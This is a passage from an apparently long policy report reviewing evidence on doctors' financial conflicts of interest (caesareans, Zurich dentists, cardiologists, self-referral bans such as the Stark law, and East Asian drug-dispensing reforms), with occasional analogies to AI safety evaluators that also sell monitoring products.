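California also had hospitals with the opposite incentive. Some health maintenance organisations, insurers that arrange care for their members, run their own hospitals and pay most of their doctors a salary. A caesarean costs such a hospital money. The caesarean rate for mothers who were not doctors was about 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital, as the model implies for well-informed patients.

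Care in the insurer-owned hospitals was cheaper but not always better. Among mothers who were not doctors, severe tears were 3.4 percentage points more common there than in ordinary hospitals, and heavy bleeding after birth was 1.8 points more common. Some extra tears are unavoidable when more women give birth vaginally, but the extra bleeding may be a sign of undertreatment. Mothers who were doctors avoided the increase in bleeding. In ordinary hospitals, they had fewer tears and infections than other mothers despite having fewer caesareans.

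Johnson and Rehavi cannot entirely rule out that obstetricians take more care with colleagues. If they do, the extra effort does not show in hospital charges, which were 2.6% lower for mothers who were doctors than for other mothers at the same hospitals.

*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) compared doctors with other patients across a wider range of care, including both treatments that guidelines recommend and treatments of little value, and found a much smaller difference. Doctors followed the guidelines only slightly more often than other patients, and not in every case. The study included more than 35,000 doctors, according to MDedge's *As patients, physicians fare nearly the same as everyone else*, and used ten years of data from the US Military Health System, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal.

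These findings are compatible because Johnson and Rehavi studied one procedure with a clear profit attached, while Frakes and colleagues measured whether care followed guidelines, whatever the doctor earned from it. If doctors who are patients themselves accept nearly as much low-value care as other patients, ignorance cannot be the main reason patients accept it. Many doctors probably believe in the care they provide or provide it out of habit. A safety vendor may recommend its own monitor for the same reasons, and a rule aimed only at dishonesty would not prevent such overselling.

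### A healthy patient and 180 dentists

Hospital records rarely show what a patient needed. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel therefore sent a patient whose needs they knew to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. The patient, a man in his twenties, brought the same X-ray to every visit. He had slight decay between two teeth, confined to the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against a filling in such cases, and four dentists who helped with the study independently agreed that he needed no treatment.

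Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six fillings each, across 13 different teeth, at an average cost of about $550. Most Zurich dentists own their practices, and patients pay nearly all the cost, so the dentist profits directly from a filling.

Dentists with more free time recommended more unneeded work. Each extra day's wait for an appointment lowered the chance of such a recommendation by more than one percentage point. This fits Evans's idea of a doctor with too few patients. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference, as Gottschalk and colleagues also report in the 2020 journal version. Counting doctors in an area, as the early studies did, may therefore be a poor way to find doctors who are short of work. Causation could also run the other way, since a dentist who recommends needless fillings may lose patients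 and so have more free appointments.

The 28% does not measure how much selling fillings biases advice, because every dentist in the experiment sold fillings and there was no comparison group with nothing to gain. The four advisers thought the case left hardly any room for error, but profit alone does not easily explain why dentists picked 13 different teeth. The patient also had two even smaller spots of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling, which may have misled some dentists. Gottschalk and colleagues could not run a matching experiment on undertreatment because it would have meant leaving a patient without care he needed.

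### Cardiologists who can treat what they find

The closest medical parallel to an evaluator that sells a remedy comes from Afendulis and Kessler's study of heart patients. To find blocked arteries, a cardiologist threads a thin tube to the heart and takes images. Some patients then need only drugs. Others have an angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon, or bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts in a vessel to carry blood around the blockage. All cardiologists can diagnose and prescribe drugs, but only interventional cardiologists can perform an angioplasty, and no cardiologist performs bypass surgery.

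Afendulis and Kessler studied about 106,000 Medicare patients who had the diagnostic test in 1998. Interventional cardiologists might see sicker patients, which could make a direct comparison misleading, so the study used the mix of cardiologists in each patient's region as an instrument. An instrument here is something that affects which kind of doctor a patient sees but should not otherwise affect the outcome. Interventional cardiologists diagnosed 87% of patients in regions where they were common and 66% elsewhere. Patients in the two groups of regions had spent almost the same time in hospital in the year before.

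Among patients diagnosed by interventional cardiologists, who perform angioplasties, 30.3% had the procedure, against 22.6% of other cardiologists' patients. They were less likely to have bypass surgery (21.7% against 24.0%) or non-surgical care (47.9% against 53.4%). Diagnosis by an interventional cardiologist raised spending over the next year by $2,847 per patient, or about 10%, with no clear overall change in deaths or in readmissions for heart attack or heart failure.

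However, the extra angioplasties did not cause the extra spending. The table splits the extra spending into the part due to moving patients to angioplasty and the part due to differences among patients who had the same treatment. Each figure is an average over all patients.

| Source of the difference | Spending per patient | Deaths within a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty instead of bypass | −$1,024 | −0.06 |
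| Angioplasty instead of non-surgical care | +$535 | −0.04 |
| Differences among angioplasty patients | +$1,179 | −0.06 |
| Differences among bypass patients | +$1,744 | −1.20 |
| Differences among non-surgical patients | +$414 | +0.89 |
| **Total** | **+$2,847** | **−0.46** |

Moving patients to angioplasty saved about $490 per patient on balance, because bypass surgery costs much more, but it slightly raised readmissions for heart attacks. Costs still rose, mainly because spending was higher on patients who had the same type of treatment.

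Bypass patients, whom the interventional cardiologist referred to a surgeon, benefited most. Afendulis and Kessler suggest that these cardiologists may be better at choosing who should have a bypass or at matching patients with surgeons. If so, letting the doctor who treats also diagnose has a real benefit. Patients who had no surgery were harmed, perhaps because interventional cardiologists had less skill or less reason to look after them. The evidence for that harm is weaker, since the increase in deaths is significant only at the 10% level.

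The $2,847 spending estimate also depends heavily on statistical adjustments for patients, doctors and hospitals. Before adjustment, the gap between the two kinds of cardiologist was only $216, and patients in regions with many interventional cardiologists cost $578 less in the year after diagnosis than patients elsewhere. Afendulis and Kessler argue that this regional difference would, if anything, make their estimate too low, but the estimate is still only as reliable as the adjustments.

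### Cardiologists who work with surgeons

A doctor can also have an interest in a treatment that a colleague provides. Heebsh (2020), in *Vertical Integration and Treatment Choices*, compared cardiologists who worked in the same practice as heart surgeons with those who did not. Cardiologists who work with surgeons resemble evaluation staff at an AI company who sell nothing themselves but whose colleagues sell products. The study covered about 676,000 diagnostic tests on Medicare patients between 2008 and 2012, a period in which the share of tests by cardiologists who worked with surgeons rose from 15% to 27%.

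Cardiologists who join surgeons may already favour surgery, so Heebsh used a change in Medicare fees in 2010 as an instrument. The change made it more profitable to bill through a hospital outpatient department than through a doctor's office, which encouraged many cardiologists to sell their practices. Some cardiologists gained more than others because their mix of procedures differed.

By this method, working with a surgeon raised the share of patients who had bypass surgery by 0.64 percentage points, or 7.7%. Spending over the next 180 days rose by $1,879, or 7.8%, and deaths rose by 0.83 percentage points, or 18.7%. The operations explain less than 5% of the extra deaths. The clearest increase in deaths was among patients treated only with drugs, who also had fewer follow-up visits. Afendulis and Kessler had found signs of the same problem. Together, these findings suggest that a seller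 may neglect people who do not need what it sells.

The result for deaths is much less secure than the one for surgery and needs confirmation. When Heebsh compared the same cardiologists before and after they joined a surgeon's practice, bypass surgery still rose, but the estimated change in deaths was close to zero. The fee change could also have affected care directly, because it cut the income of cardiologists who stayed independent.

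Brady Post and colleagues later studied cardiologists who work for hospitals, using Medicare claims from 2013 to 2020 for patients newly diagnosed with stable angina, a type of chest pain that doctors have much discretion in treating (Healthcare Innovation, *Researchers Find Link Between Cardiologist Integration in Networks and Care Intensity*). Patients whose cardiologist worked for a hospital were more likely to have intensive hospital procedures than patients of independent cardiologists (Axios, *Cardiac care is more intense in hospitals, study finds*, 2023).

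### Treatment and diagnosis

Most of these studies measure treatment and spending, and provide little evidence about whether doctors misreported the diagnosis. A Medicare claim shows that a patient had an angioplasty, but not how narrow the artery was or what the cardiologist told the patient. A cardiologist could describe a blockage accurately and still be too quick to recommend treating it. This limits what we can learn from the medical evidence about AI evaluators, whose main product is the diagnosis.

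The Zurich experiment comes closer, because the researchers knew the patient's condition. But a dentist who recommended a filling may have exaggerated the decay, misread the X-ray, or read it correctly and preferred to drill early.

Gruber and Owings found one hint of misreporting. In states where births fell, obstetricians recorded more cases of fetal and maternal distress. Pregnancies may have become riskier, but obstetricians who want to perform more caesareans also have to record diagnoses that justify them. We can't tell from the hospital records which explanation is right.

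## What happened when doctors owned the tests they ordered, and did bans stop it?

In the 1980s, many American doctors bought shares in scanning centres, laboratories and physical therapy clinics, then sent their own patients there. Congress and some states later banned much of this self-referral. The bans are medicine's most direct attempt to separate recommending a service from selling it. Researchers have measured the problem many times but have hardly ever studied how a ban affects it.

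### The studies that prompted the bans

In an influential 1990 study, Bruce Hillman and colleagues used private insurance claims to compare doctors who had imaging equipment in their offices with doctors who always sent patients to a radiologist. The study covered 65,517 episodes of outpatient care for four common complaints, including low back pain. For each complaint, the doctors with their own equipment used imaging at least four times as often. A later study of more varied complaints found ratios between 1.7 and 7.7, according to Axis Imaging News' *Driving Up Costs*.

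The large ratios don't show that the owners ordered too much, because the other doctors may have ordered too little. Hillman and colleagues did not claim to know which group was right. Doctors who rely heavily on imaging also have more reason to buy the equipment.

Florida then surveyed its laboratories, imaging centres and other health businesses about who owned them. The economists Jean Mitchell and Elton Scott reported that at least 40% of the state's practising doctors had a stake in a business to which they could refer patients. Patients at physical therapy clinics with doctor owners made 39% to 45% more visits than patients at other clinics. Licensed therapists at the other clinics spent about 60% more time on each visit, so the doctor-owned clinics seem to have sold more visits with less care in each.

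Mitchell and Jonathan Sunshine also studied radiation treatment for cancer. Referring doctors owned or part-owned an unusually large number of radiation centres in Florida. Treatment at the state's free-standing centres was 40% to 60% more frequent and more expensive than in the rest of the country, and cancer deaths were no lower.

In California, Alex Swedlow and colleagues examined 6,581 claims for injuries at work. Doctors with financial ties to scanning centres ordered 78% of the magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans in the sample, and reviewers judged a third of those scans unwarranted, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Workers comp data fuels state referral ban bill*. In the published paper, reviewers judged 38% of scans inappropriate when the doctor had a financial tie, and 28% even when the doctor had none.

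### What the Stark law bans

Congress passed the federal ban, named after its sponsor, Congressman Pete Stark, in 1989. That same year, the health department's inspector general reported that patients of doctors with a stake in a laboratory received 45% more laboratory tests than Medicare patients in general. The ban at first covered only laboratories, but Congress extended it to many other services in 1993, after the Florida and California studies.

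The law, which the Maryland Health Services Cost Review Commission (2018) summarises, works in three steps:

1. A doctor, or a member of the doctor's immediate family, owns part of a business or has a compensation arrangement with it.
2. The doctor wants to send a Medicare patient there for one of twelve kinds of service. They include laboratory tests, scans, radiation treatment, physical therapy, medical equipment for the home, outpatient drugs and hospital care.
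3. Unless an exception applies, the doctor may not make the referral, and nobody may bill Medicare for the service.

The government does not have to prove that the doctor meant to profit or that the test was unnecessary. This makes the rule much easier to apply to credence goods, since an outsider cannot judge whether the service was needed.

The most important exception covers services inside a doctor's own practice. The referring doctor, a colleague in the same group or someone they supervise must provide the service, normally in a building where the group practises, and the group must bill for it. Its purpose was to let a patient have a test during the visit. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Maryland Provider-Carrier Workgroup* (2015) notes that few doctors' offices had scanners when Congress wrote the law, but MRI and computed tomography (CT) machines later became cheaper, and practices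 outside radiology began to buy them.

The law therefore stops a surgeon from owning a tenth of an outside scanning centre but allows the surgeon's practice to own a whole scanner in its own office. The practice keeps all the profit from that scanner, so it may well have a stronger incentive to order scans than a part-owner would.

### What doctors did after they gained a stake

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published four reports on self-referral under this exception from 2012 to 2014. Medicare's claim forms do not record whether a doctor has a financial stake in a service, so GAO had to infer it. *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012) counted a scan as self-referred if the same provider ordered and performed it, or if the ordering and performing providers had financial ties to the same entity.

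Self-referred MRI scans in doctors' offices rose from about 380,000 in 2004 to 700,000 in 2010, while other MRI scans in offices and independent centres rose by 12%. In 2010 the average self-referring doctor ordered 36.4 MRI scans for Medicare patients, compared with 14.4 for other doctors. The gap remained when GAO compared practices of similar size or in similar places, and the self-referrers' patients were slightly healthier. However, GAO counted a doctor as self-referring after just one self-referred scan. Doctors who order many scans are more likely to meet that threshold, which probably widens the gap.

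GAO also followed doctors it called "switchers", who started to self-refer in 2009 because they had bought or leased equipment or joined a group that already had it. The table shows how their referrals changed between 2008 and 2010, using figures from GAO's reports on imaging, pathology (the examination of tissue samples) and physical therapy.

| Service | Doctors who began to self-refer | Doctors who did not self-refer |
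|---|---|---|
| MRI scans | +67% | −7% |
| CT scans | +67% | −2% |
| Pathology | +14% to +59%, depending on specialty | Much smaller rise |
| Physical therapy (family doctors) | +33% | +14% |

The 67% figure for scans overstates the effect of the financial stake, because a doctor who joins a large group may also see more patients, or different ones, and pick up the group's habits. Among doctors who stayed in the same practice, MRI referrals rose by 21.0% and CT referrals by 14.4%. These are better estimates, though GAO did not match the doctors with similar ones who remained without a scanner.

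GAO's best-known figure is its estimate that self-referring doctors made over 400,000 extra referrals for scans in 2010, which cost Medicare about $109 million. GAO compared these doctors' referrals with the number they would have made at the same rate as other doctors of the same specialty and practice size. The difference was 143,303 MRI scans and 283,725 CT scans. GAO thought the cost was probably higher, because the estimate left out specialties with fewer than 1,000 self-referring doctors. But the estimate could also be too high, because it attributes the whole gap between the two groups to self-referral. If doctors who order more scans are more likely to buy scanners, part of the gap would have existed anyway.

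GAO's pathology report, *Action Needed to Address Higher Use of Anatomic Pathology Services*, used a similar method. It estimated that there were 918,000 extra services in 2010, at a cost of $69 million.

A third report, GAO's *Higher Use of Costly Prostate Cancer Treatment by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2013), covered an expensive form of radiation for prostate cancer. Doctors who began to self-refer in 2008 or 2009 sent 37% of their patients diagnosed in 2007 for this treatment, and 54% of those diagnosed in 2009. The share changed much less among other doctors. Self-referring doctors were less likely to recommend surgery or radioactive implants, which cost less and often suit the patient equally well.

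The results for physical therapy were weaker. In GAO's *Medicare Physical Therapy* (2014), self-referring doctors generally sent more patients to therapy, but each patient received fewer services. Self-referring family doctors in cities, for example, sent 43% to 87% more patients than comparable doctors but gave each one 12% to 28% fewer services. Self-referring orthopaedic surgeons generally ordered less therapy in total than other orthopaedic surgeons. From 2004 to 2010, self-referred therapy stayed roughly flat per Medicare patient, while other therapy grew by about 41%. In a statement published by the House Ways and Means Committee Democrats, Senator Charles Grassley, one of the politicians who requested the series, called these findings "less clear" than the earlier ones.

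Perhaps therapy differs because a course takes many hours of staff time. A scanner is expensive to buy, but each extra scan costs little to perform, so nearly all the fee is profit. GAO did not test this explanation.

### Heavy users may buy the scanners

Laurence Baker, a health economist at Stanford, used Medicare claims to test whether doctors' use of MRI changed when they began to bill for it. He followed 11,844 orthopaedic surgeons and 5,993 neurologists. About 4,200 of them started billing during the study, and their use of MRI jumped when they did. According to HealthExec's *Non-rad MRImore studies, more costs*, the scans could be very profitable in those years because Medicare's fees could greatly exceed the cost of buying and running a machine.

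Ohsfeldt, Li and Schneider (2015), in *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume*, reached the opposite conclusion. They surveyed orthopaedic practices to learn exactly when each had acquired its first scanner, then matched 23 practices that acquired one between 2007 and 2009 with 23 that had none. They compared each doctor's Medicare scans in the year before the purchase and the year after. Scanning rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The estimated effect of a new scanner was small and, in the main analysis, slightly negative.

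The practices that bought scanners had already been ordering more scans than the others. Comparing owners with non-owners at one point in time would therefore include this existing difference in the estimated effect of ownership. GAO's figures show the same pattern for MRI but not for CT. In 2008, before they had a stake, doctors who would later self-refer for MRI ordered 22% more MRI scans than other doctors, while those who would later self-refer for CT ordered slightly fewer CT scans than other doctors.

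Ohsfeldt and colleagues also criticise studies that infer who owns a facility from doctors' referral patterns and then use ownership to explain those patterns. Their own study could easily miss a moderate effect because it had only 46 practices. The survey data may also have linked some doctors to the wrong practice, which would hide an effect.

The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, whose members own many of these scanners, paid for the study. Researchers on the other side have similar ties. In *Urologists' use of intensity-modulated radiation therapy for prostate cancer*, Mitchell found that urologists who bought radiation equipment increased its use by 16.4 percentage points more than urologists who did not. The American Society for Radiation Oncology, whose members compete with urologists for these patients, funded that work. A urologists' association told Imaging Technology News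 (2013) that the society wanted to persuade lawmakers to give its members a monopoly.

GAO, which has no stake in either specialty, got a similar result for prostate radiation, finding a rise of 17 points among doctors who began to self-refer. The evidence that a financial stake raises use is less consistent for MRI in orthopaedics.

### Did the extra tests find anything?

Yield, the share of tests that find a real problem, is a better indication of how many patients needed a scan than the number of scans done. A doctor who exaggerates the need for testing will test people who are less likely to be ill, so more of the results will be normal.

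Even a small fall in yield, the share of tests that find something wrong, can mean that many of the extra tests were of little use. Suppose a doctor orders 100 scans and 75 find a problem. The doctor then buys a scanner and orders 20 more scans, and only 8 of those find a problem. Overall yield falls only from 75% to 69%, even though 12 of the 20 extra scans found nothing.

Matthew Lungren and colleagues applied this test to knees in 2013. They compared 350 consecutive MRI scans ordered by orthopaedic surgeons who had a financial interest in the machine with 350 ordered by surgeons in the same area who had none. In the first group, 33% of scans were normal, versus 25% in the second. The abnormal scans in both groups showed about the same number of injuries per knee, which suggests that the patients were fairly similar. An earlier study of 500 lower-back scans found a wider gap, with 42% normal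 when the doctor had a financial interest and 23% when the doctor did not.

Each of these studies compared only two groups of doctors, so a difference in local habits could explain much of the result. A normal scan isn't always wasted, because it may spare a patient an operation. Abnormal results can also make excessive scanning look justified, since scans of older backs and knees often show wear unrelated to the pain.

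The strongest evidence on how often the tests found disease comes from prostate biopsies. A urologist takes several tissue specimens from the prostate, and a pathologist checks them for cancer. Medicare paid for each specimen separately, so a urology practice with its own pathology service earned more by sending more specimens. Jean Mitchell reported in 2012 that urologists in such practices billed for an average of 4.3 more specimens per biopsy than other urologists, who sent about six. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, she found that the cancer detection rate was 12 percentage points lower for the urologists whose practices had their own pathology service.

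Taking more samples from the same man should, if anything, find more cancer. The lower rate suggests that urologists with a stake were performing biopsies on men who were less likely to have cancer. Associations of pathologists and laboratories, which would gain from a ban, funded the study. Urologists could reply that a lower threshold for biopsy catches some cancers early, and a detection rate alone isn't enough to judge whether that benefit justifies the extra procedures.

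Yield is useful only if the person reading the results has no incentive to find something. A scanner owner who also reads the images could keep yield high by reporting trivial changes as disease. Using yield to check an AI evaluator's findings would have the same problem.

### Speed and convenience

Doctors who defend in-office testing say it speeds up diagnosis, makes care easier to coordinate and saves patients a trip. Ohsfeldt and colleagues add that a practice with its own scanner controls the schedule and can supervise quality. Some Maryland orthopaedic surgeons told the state that when they managed the imaging staff themselves, the images were better and fewer patients needed repeat scans.

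These benefits are plausible, and self-referring doctors do provide ordinary X-rays quickly. In Medicare data that Jonathan Sunshine and Mythreyi Bhargavan published in 2010, these doctors provided 74% of simple X-rays on the day of the visit, but only 15% of advanced imaging such as CT and MRI. Sunshine, Bhargavan and a colleague concluded that limits on self-referral "may be appropriate" for everything except X-rays, Diagnostic Imaging reported.

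The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, also found that fewer than a quarter of MRI and CT scans took place on the day the patient saw the doctor. The share was 8.4% for brain MRI, according to GAO. A study described in the Harvard Gazette's *Economic motivation could underlie some ordering of imaging tests* (2007) found that fewer than 20% of CT and MRI scans were done on the same day as the visit. Scott Gazelle, who led the study, also tested the claim that self-referring doctors have sicker patients. Adjusting for age and other illnesses increased the difference in imaging between them and other doctors.

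Congress created the exception mainly so that patients could have a test during the visit. Most advanced scans do not fit that purpose, though a patient who returns on another day may still prefer a familiar office to a hospital. The same data support keeping X-rays in the exception, because sending every patient with a possible broken wrist to another building would delay care and save little.

### Did the bans reduce testing?

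Doctors who order more tests after gaining a financial stake in them may not order fewer after losing it. Their habits may persist, or another party with a financial interest in testing may take over the equipment. If doctors who already ordered many scans were more likely to buy scanners, taking the scanners away would change little.

Maryland is the only place to directly test a ban on self-referral for scans. Its 1993 law is stricter than the Stark law because it covers all health services, all licensed practitioners, and privately insured patients as well as those on Medicare. It makes an exception for in-office services, but MRI, CT and radiation treatment qualify only if the practice consists entirely of radiologists. No other state had such a law, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Maryland court upholds self referral ban*, and for years Maryland did not enforce it. Some orthopaedic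 practices read the law as allowing them to own scanners and bought them. In January 2011 the state's highest court ruled against these practices, and they had to give the scanners up.

The Maryland Health Care Commission hired the consultancy Braid-Forbes Health Research to measure what happened next. Braid-Forbes compared five of these practices with similar ones that had never owned a scanner and, for privately insured patients, with the state's other orthopaedic surgeons. It counted eight common types of MRI wherever patients had them, including at hospitals. The table shows the number of scans per 100 patients.

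| Patients and practices | 2010, before the ban took effect | 2012, after |
|---|---|---|
| Privately insured: practices that gave up scanners | 31.3 | 30.6 |
| Privately insured: similar practices | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| Privately insured: other orthopaedic surgeons | 25.1 | 23.0 |
| Medicare: practices that gave up scanners | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| Medicare: similar practices | 25.3 | 24.8 |

Among privately insured patients, scanning fell no faster in the former owners' practices than elsewhere. Among Medicare patients, it fell slightly faster, by 1.3 scans per 100 patients, compared with 0.5 elsewhere. After adjusting for age, sex and type of insurance, the consultants found no consistent link between ownership and the chance of a scan. The practices had ordered more scans than others while they owned the machines, and they still ordered more a year after losing them.

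Opponents and supporters of the ban both said the result supported them, opponents because the ban had not reduced scanning and supporters because the practices that bought scanners ordered the most scans. The study cannot settle the argument because it has no data from before the practices bought the machines. They may always have ordered more scans. Or they may have formed habits as owners that continued after they gave up ownership, and one year may be too short to see those habits fade. One of the five practices also had no MRI bills in 2010, so it may have stopped scanning before the ruling.

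It's hard to judge the ban's effect by comparing Maryland with the rest of the country, because the state hardly enforced the law for most of the period from 2003 to 2012. In 2008, Medicare patients in Maryland had 8.6 of these scans per 100 people, against 9.4 nationally, a difference that a working ban might produce. But from 2003 to 2012, the total number of scans grew by 67% in Maryland and 43% nationally.

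The commission wrote in January 2015 that Maryland was the only place where researchers had studied the effect of giving up ownership. There seems to be no convincing before-and-after study of the Stark law. It took effect nationwide, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and in-office scanning grew rapidly under its main exception. Medical spending on injured workers fell after California banned doctors from referring them to surgical centres in which the doctors had a stake. But the same package of laws cut doctors' fees, capped therapy visits and required generic drugs where possible, according to the California Health Care Foundation, so the ban's share of the savings is unknown.

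The Congressional Budget Office estimated that removing advanced imaging, pathology, radiation treatment and physical therapy from the in-office exception would save Medicare at least $3.4 billion over ten years, as reported by the AIM Coalition (2014), which represents groups that would receive the redirected patients. The forecast assumes that use of these services would fall once doctors no longer had a financial stake in them, but use did not fall in Maryland's first year.

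Doctors have also found ways around the bans. In 2007 Jean Mitchell studied a large Californian insurer's records and found that 61% of the doctors who billed for MRI scans of their own patients did not own the machine. They leased it or paid its owner for each scan, and kept the rest of the insurer's payment. Mitchell thought some of these deals might break the law. Medicare has since prohibited some pay-per-scan leases.

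Hospitals can still employ the doctors who refer patients to their scanners. A Massachusetts study found that the odds of an inappropriate MRI referral rose by about 20% after doctors became hospital employees, according to Health Imaging's *Odds of inappropriate MRI referral jump 20%*. The hospital profits from the scans even if its salaried doctors don't. A ban on doctors' ownership could therefore replace one conflict of interest with another if it pushes practices to sell themselves to hospitals.

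Regulators have disagreed about what to do. GAO asked Medicare to add a marker to its claim forms so that officials could see which services doctors had referred to themselves. The health department replied that this would be complex and would not reduce overuse, and it still opposed the idea in January 2025. The Maryland Health Services Cost Review Commission reexamined the state's stricter law in 2018 and advised keeping the ban as long as insurers pay a fee for each service. It was open to a narrow exception for cancer treatment if doctors' pay no longer rose with the number of treatments.

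### The sleep-test rule

One Medicare rule comes closer to structural separation by keeping a diagnostic test apart from the sale of the remedy. People with obstructive sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing while they sleep, and the usual treatment is a CPAP machine, which holds the airway open with a steady flow of air. Medicare pays for the machine only if a sleep test shows enough breathing interruptions per hour, so whoever runs the test in effect decides whether the machine is sold.

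In 2008 Medicare began to accept sleep apnea tests that patients take at home. A company that supplied CPAP machines could then have posted a testing kit to a potential customer, reported a positive result and billed for the treatment. Since January 2009, Medicare has refused to pay for a CPAP machine if the supplier or an affiliate directly or indirectly provided the test behind the diagnosis. An affiliate is a person or organisation linked to the supplier by ownership or pay, so a company cannot avoid the rule by opening a separate testing business.

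Under the rule, a company can both run tests and sell machines, but Medicare won't pay it for a machine when its own test established the need. As with the Stark law, officials do not have to show that the test result was wrong. A similar rule for AI would let an evaluator sell monitors, except to clients whose need for one was based on the evaluator's own findings.

An exception covers tests in a sleep laboratory where a technician attends the patient overnight, so a sleep centre can diagnose the condition and supply the machine. The Stark law may still restrict doctors who have a stake in both, because its in-office exception does not cover most medical equipment for the home, including CPAP machines.

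There appears to be no published study of whether the sleep-test rule reduced false or borderline diagnoses. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult because Medicare had accepted home tests for less than a year when the rule began. Researchers could instead compare home tests with tests at sleep centres that also supply machines, but doctors tend to send patients with more complicated illnesses to the laboratory, so the two groups would differ even if financial interest had no effect on the results.

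## Did doctors prescribe differently once they could no longer sell drugs?

In much of East Asia, doctors used to sell the drugs they prescribed and keep the markup. From the late 1990s, several governments tried to end this, and their reforms are the nearest thing to a large natural experiment in separating advice from sales. The reforms changed the incentives of thousands of doctors on dates they had not chosen. In Taiwan and China, some providers stayed under the old rules for longer, which gives researchers a comparison group. Unlike most studies of American scanners, which followed doctors who had gained a financial interest, studies of these reforms follow doctors who lost one.

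Doctors who actually lost the profit from selling drugs prescribed fewer of them. But many found a way to keep that profit, and others made up the money by selling something else.

### What the profit does while it lasts

In Japan, doctors could legally profit from the drugs they prescribed. *Experts' agency problems* (Iizuka, 2007) examined how they chose among the many drugs for high blood pressure. The mark-up influenced their choice, though they seemed to respond more to the patient's cost than to their own profit. *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (Iizuka, 2012) examined how they chose between brand-name drugs and cheaper generic copies. Doctors again responded to the difference in mark-up, but this time they often disregarded the patient's costs, which helps explain why generics were slow to spread.

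Japan changed its fees so that hospitals and clinics earned more if they sent patients to an independent pharmacy, but it did not ban them from dispensing drugs. The share of prescription drugs that they dispensed themselves eventually fell to about 30%.

Some Swiss cantons let doctors sell drugs from their practices, while others leave this to pharmacies. In 2016 Boris Kaiser and Christian Schmid compared doctors under the two regimes, after weighting the data so that the two groups had similar recorded characteristics. Drug costs per patient were about 34% higher where doctors could dispense. The effect is large but not very certain, because the cantons may differ in ways that the data do not record. For example, a rural canton with few pharmacies has good reason to let doctors dispense, and its patients may also need different care.

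### Patients who said they would buy elsewhere

The experiment with Zurich dentists lacked a comparison group with nothing to gain. Audit studies in China provide one. People trained to pose as patients described the same complaint to many doctors, and some said they would buy any drugs elsewhere. Chinese hospitals earned a margin on drugs at the time, and doctors' bonuses depended heavily on hospital revenue. The hospital therefore had no drug profit to gain from patients who planned to buy elsewhere, even though their complaint was the same.

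Currie, Lin and Meng (2012), in *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand*, used audit studies to examine why Chinese doctors prescribed antibiotics far too often. Doctors may overprescribe for reasons other than money, such as thinking that patients want antibiotics or that the drugs will help. The experiment tested such explanations too, and Currie and colleagues concluded that the overuse was largely due to financial incentives.

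*Physician-Induced Demand* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment that Fangwen Lu published in 2014. Lu randomly varied the patient's ability to pay and whether the patient meant to buy the drugs at the doctor's hospital. When doctors expected a share of the revenue, their prescriptions cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. A doctor who chose cheaper drugs to save uninsured patients money would do so no matter who sold the drugs, but the gap largely disappeared when the patient planned to buy elsewhere.

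These experiments probably come closer than any others in medicine to measuring biased advice directly. Their weakness is that a patient who says they will buy the drugs elsewhere may change more than the doctor's profit. The doctor may also assume the patient is well informed, and that alone can affect the prescription. In a separate audit, *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang sent pairs of patients with identical flu-like complaints to the same doctor. One of each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of antibiotics. Those patients received fewer antibiotics and cheaper prescriptions, and heard more about side effects, but the conversation went less well.

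Doctors' goodwill toward a patient may matter too. Currie, Lin and Meng found that even a token gift, such as a pen, could significantly change what doctors did. If doctors treat a patient better after a small gift, they might also treat a patient worse for planning to take business elsewhere, and annoyance at the patient could explain some of the missing prescriptions.

In a study published in 2017, Ben Greiner, Le Zhang and Chengxiang Tang tested the effect of separating prescription from treatment in a laboratory market, with some participants playing doctors and others patients. Doctors prescribed less unneeded treatment when a different doctor would supply it, as credence-goods theory implies. But the participants playing doctors couldn't get around the rule by hiring a pharmacist, as thousands of real doctors could.

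### Taiwan's on-site pharmacists

In the 1990s, Taiwanese patients left almost every clinic visit with drugs. By unofficial estimates, half of what the insurer paid for those drugs was profit. In March 1997 the government began to stop clinics from dispensing, first in Taipei and Kaohsiung and a year later in Chiayi and Taichung. After doctors protested, it let clinics keep dispensing, and keep the income, if they employed an on-site pharmacist to do it.

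Chou and colleagues used about 55 million insurance claims to compare clinics in these four cities with clinics in Hsinchu and Tainan, where the policy had not yet started. The table shows averages for three months before and three months after the policy began.

| Clinics | Visits without a prescription | Drug spending per visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Taipei and Kaohsiung, 1997** | | |
| No pharmacist on site | 4.7% → 20.9% | $3.21 → $2.88 |
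| Pharmacist on site | 1.6% → 3.2% | $3.34 → $3.33 |
| Comparison cities | 2.7% → 3.8% | $3.19 → $3.24 |
| **Chiayi and Taichung, 1998** | | |
| No pharmacist on site | 3.9% → 32.6% | $3.44 → $2.29 |
| Pharmacist on site | 1.8% → 3.4% | $3.58 → $3.68 |
| Comparison cities | 2.6% → 3.7% | $3.31 → $3.36 |

Compared with the cities that had no policy, drug spending per visit fell by 12% and 36% in clinics without a pharmacist and hardly changed in clinics with one. The two kinds of clinic had followed similar trends before the policy, so profit from selling drugs is the most likely reason for the difference. The full effect of losing that profit may be larger, because clinics without a pharmacist could still dispense to some patients, including young children and the elderly.

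Most clinics kept the profit from drug sales by employing a pharmacist. Chou and colleagues found that almost none had one before the policy, but more than 60% did afterwards. In Taipei and Kaohsiung, 95% of clinics with at least 2,000 visits a month employed a pharmacist, compared with 10% of those with fewer than 400.

Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, explain this pattern with a simple condition. A clinic will add a pharmacy if

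*number of patients* > *fixed cost of the pharmacy* / *extra profit per patient*

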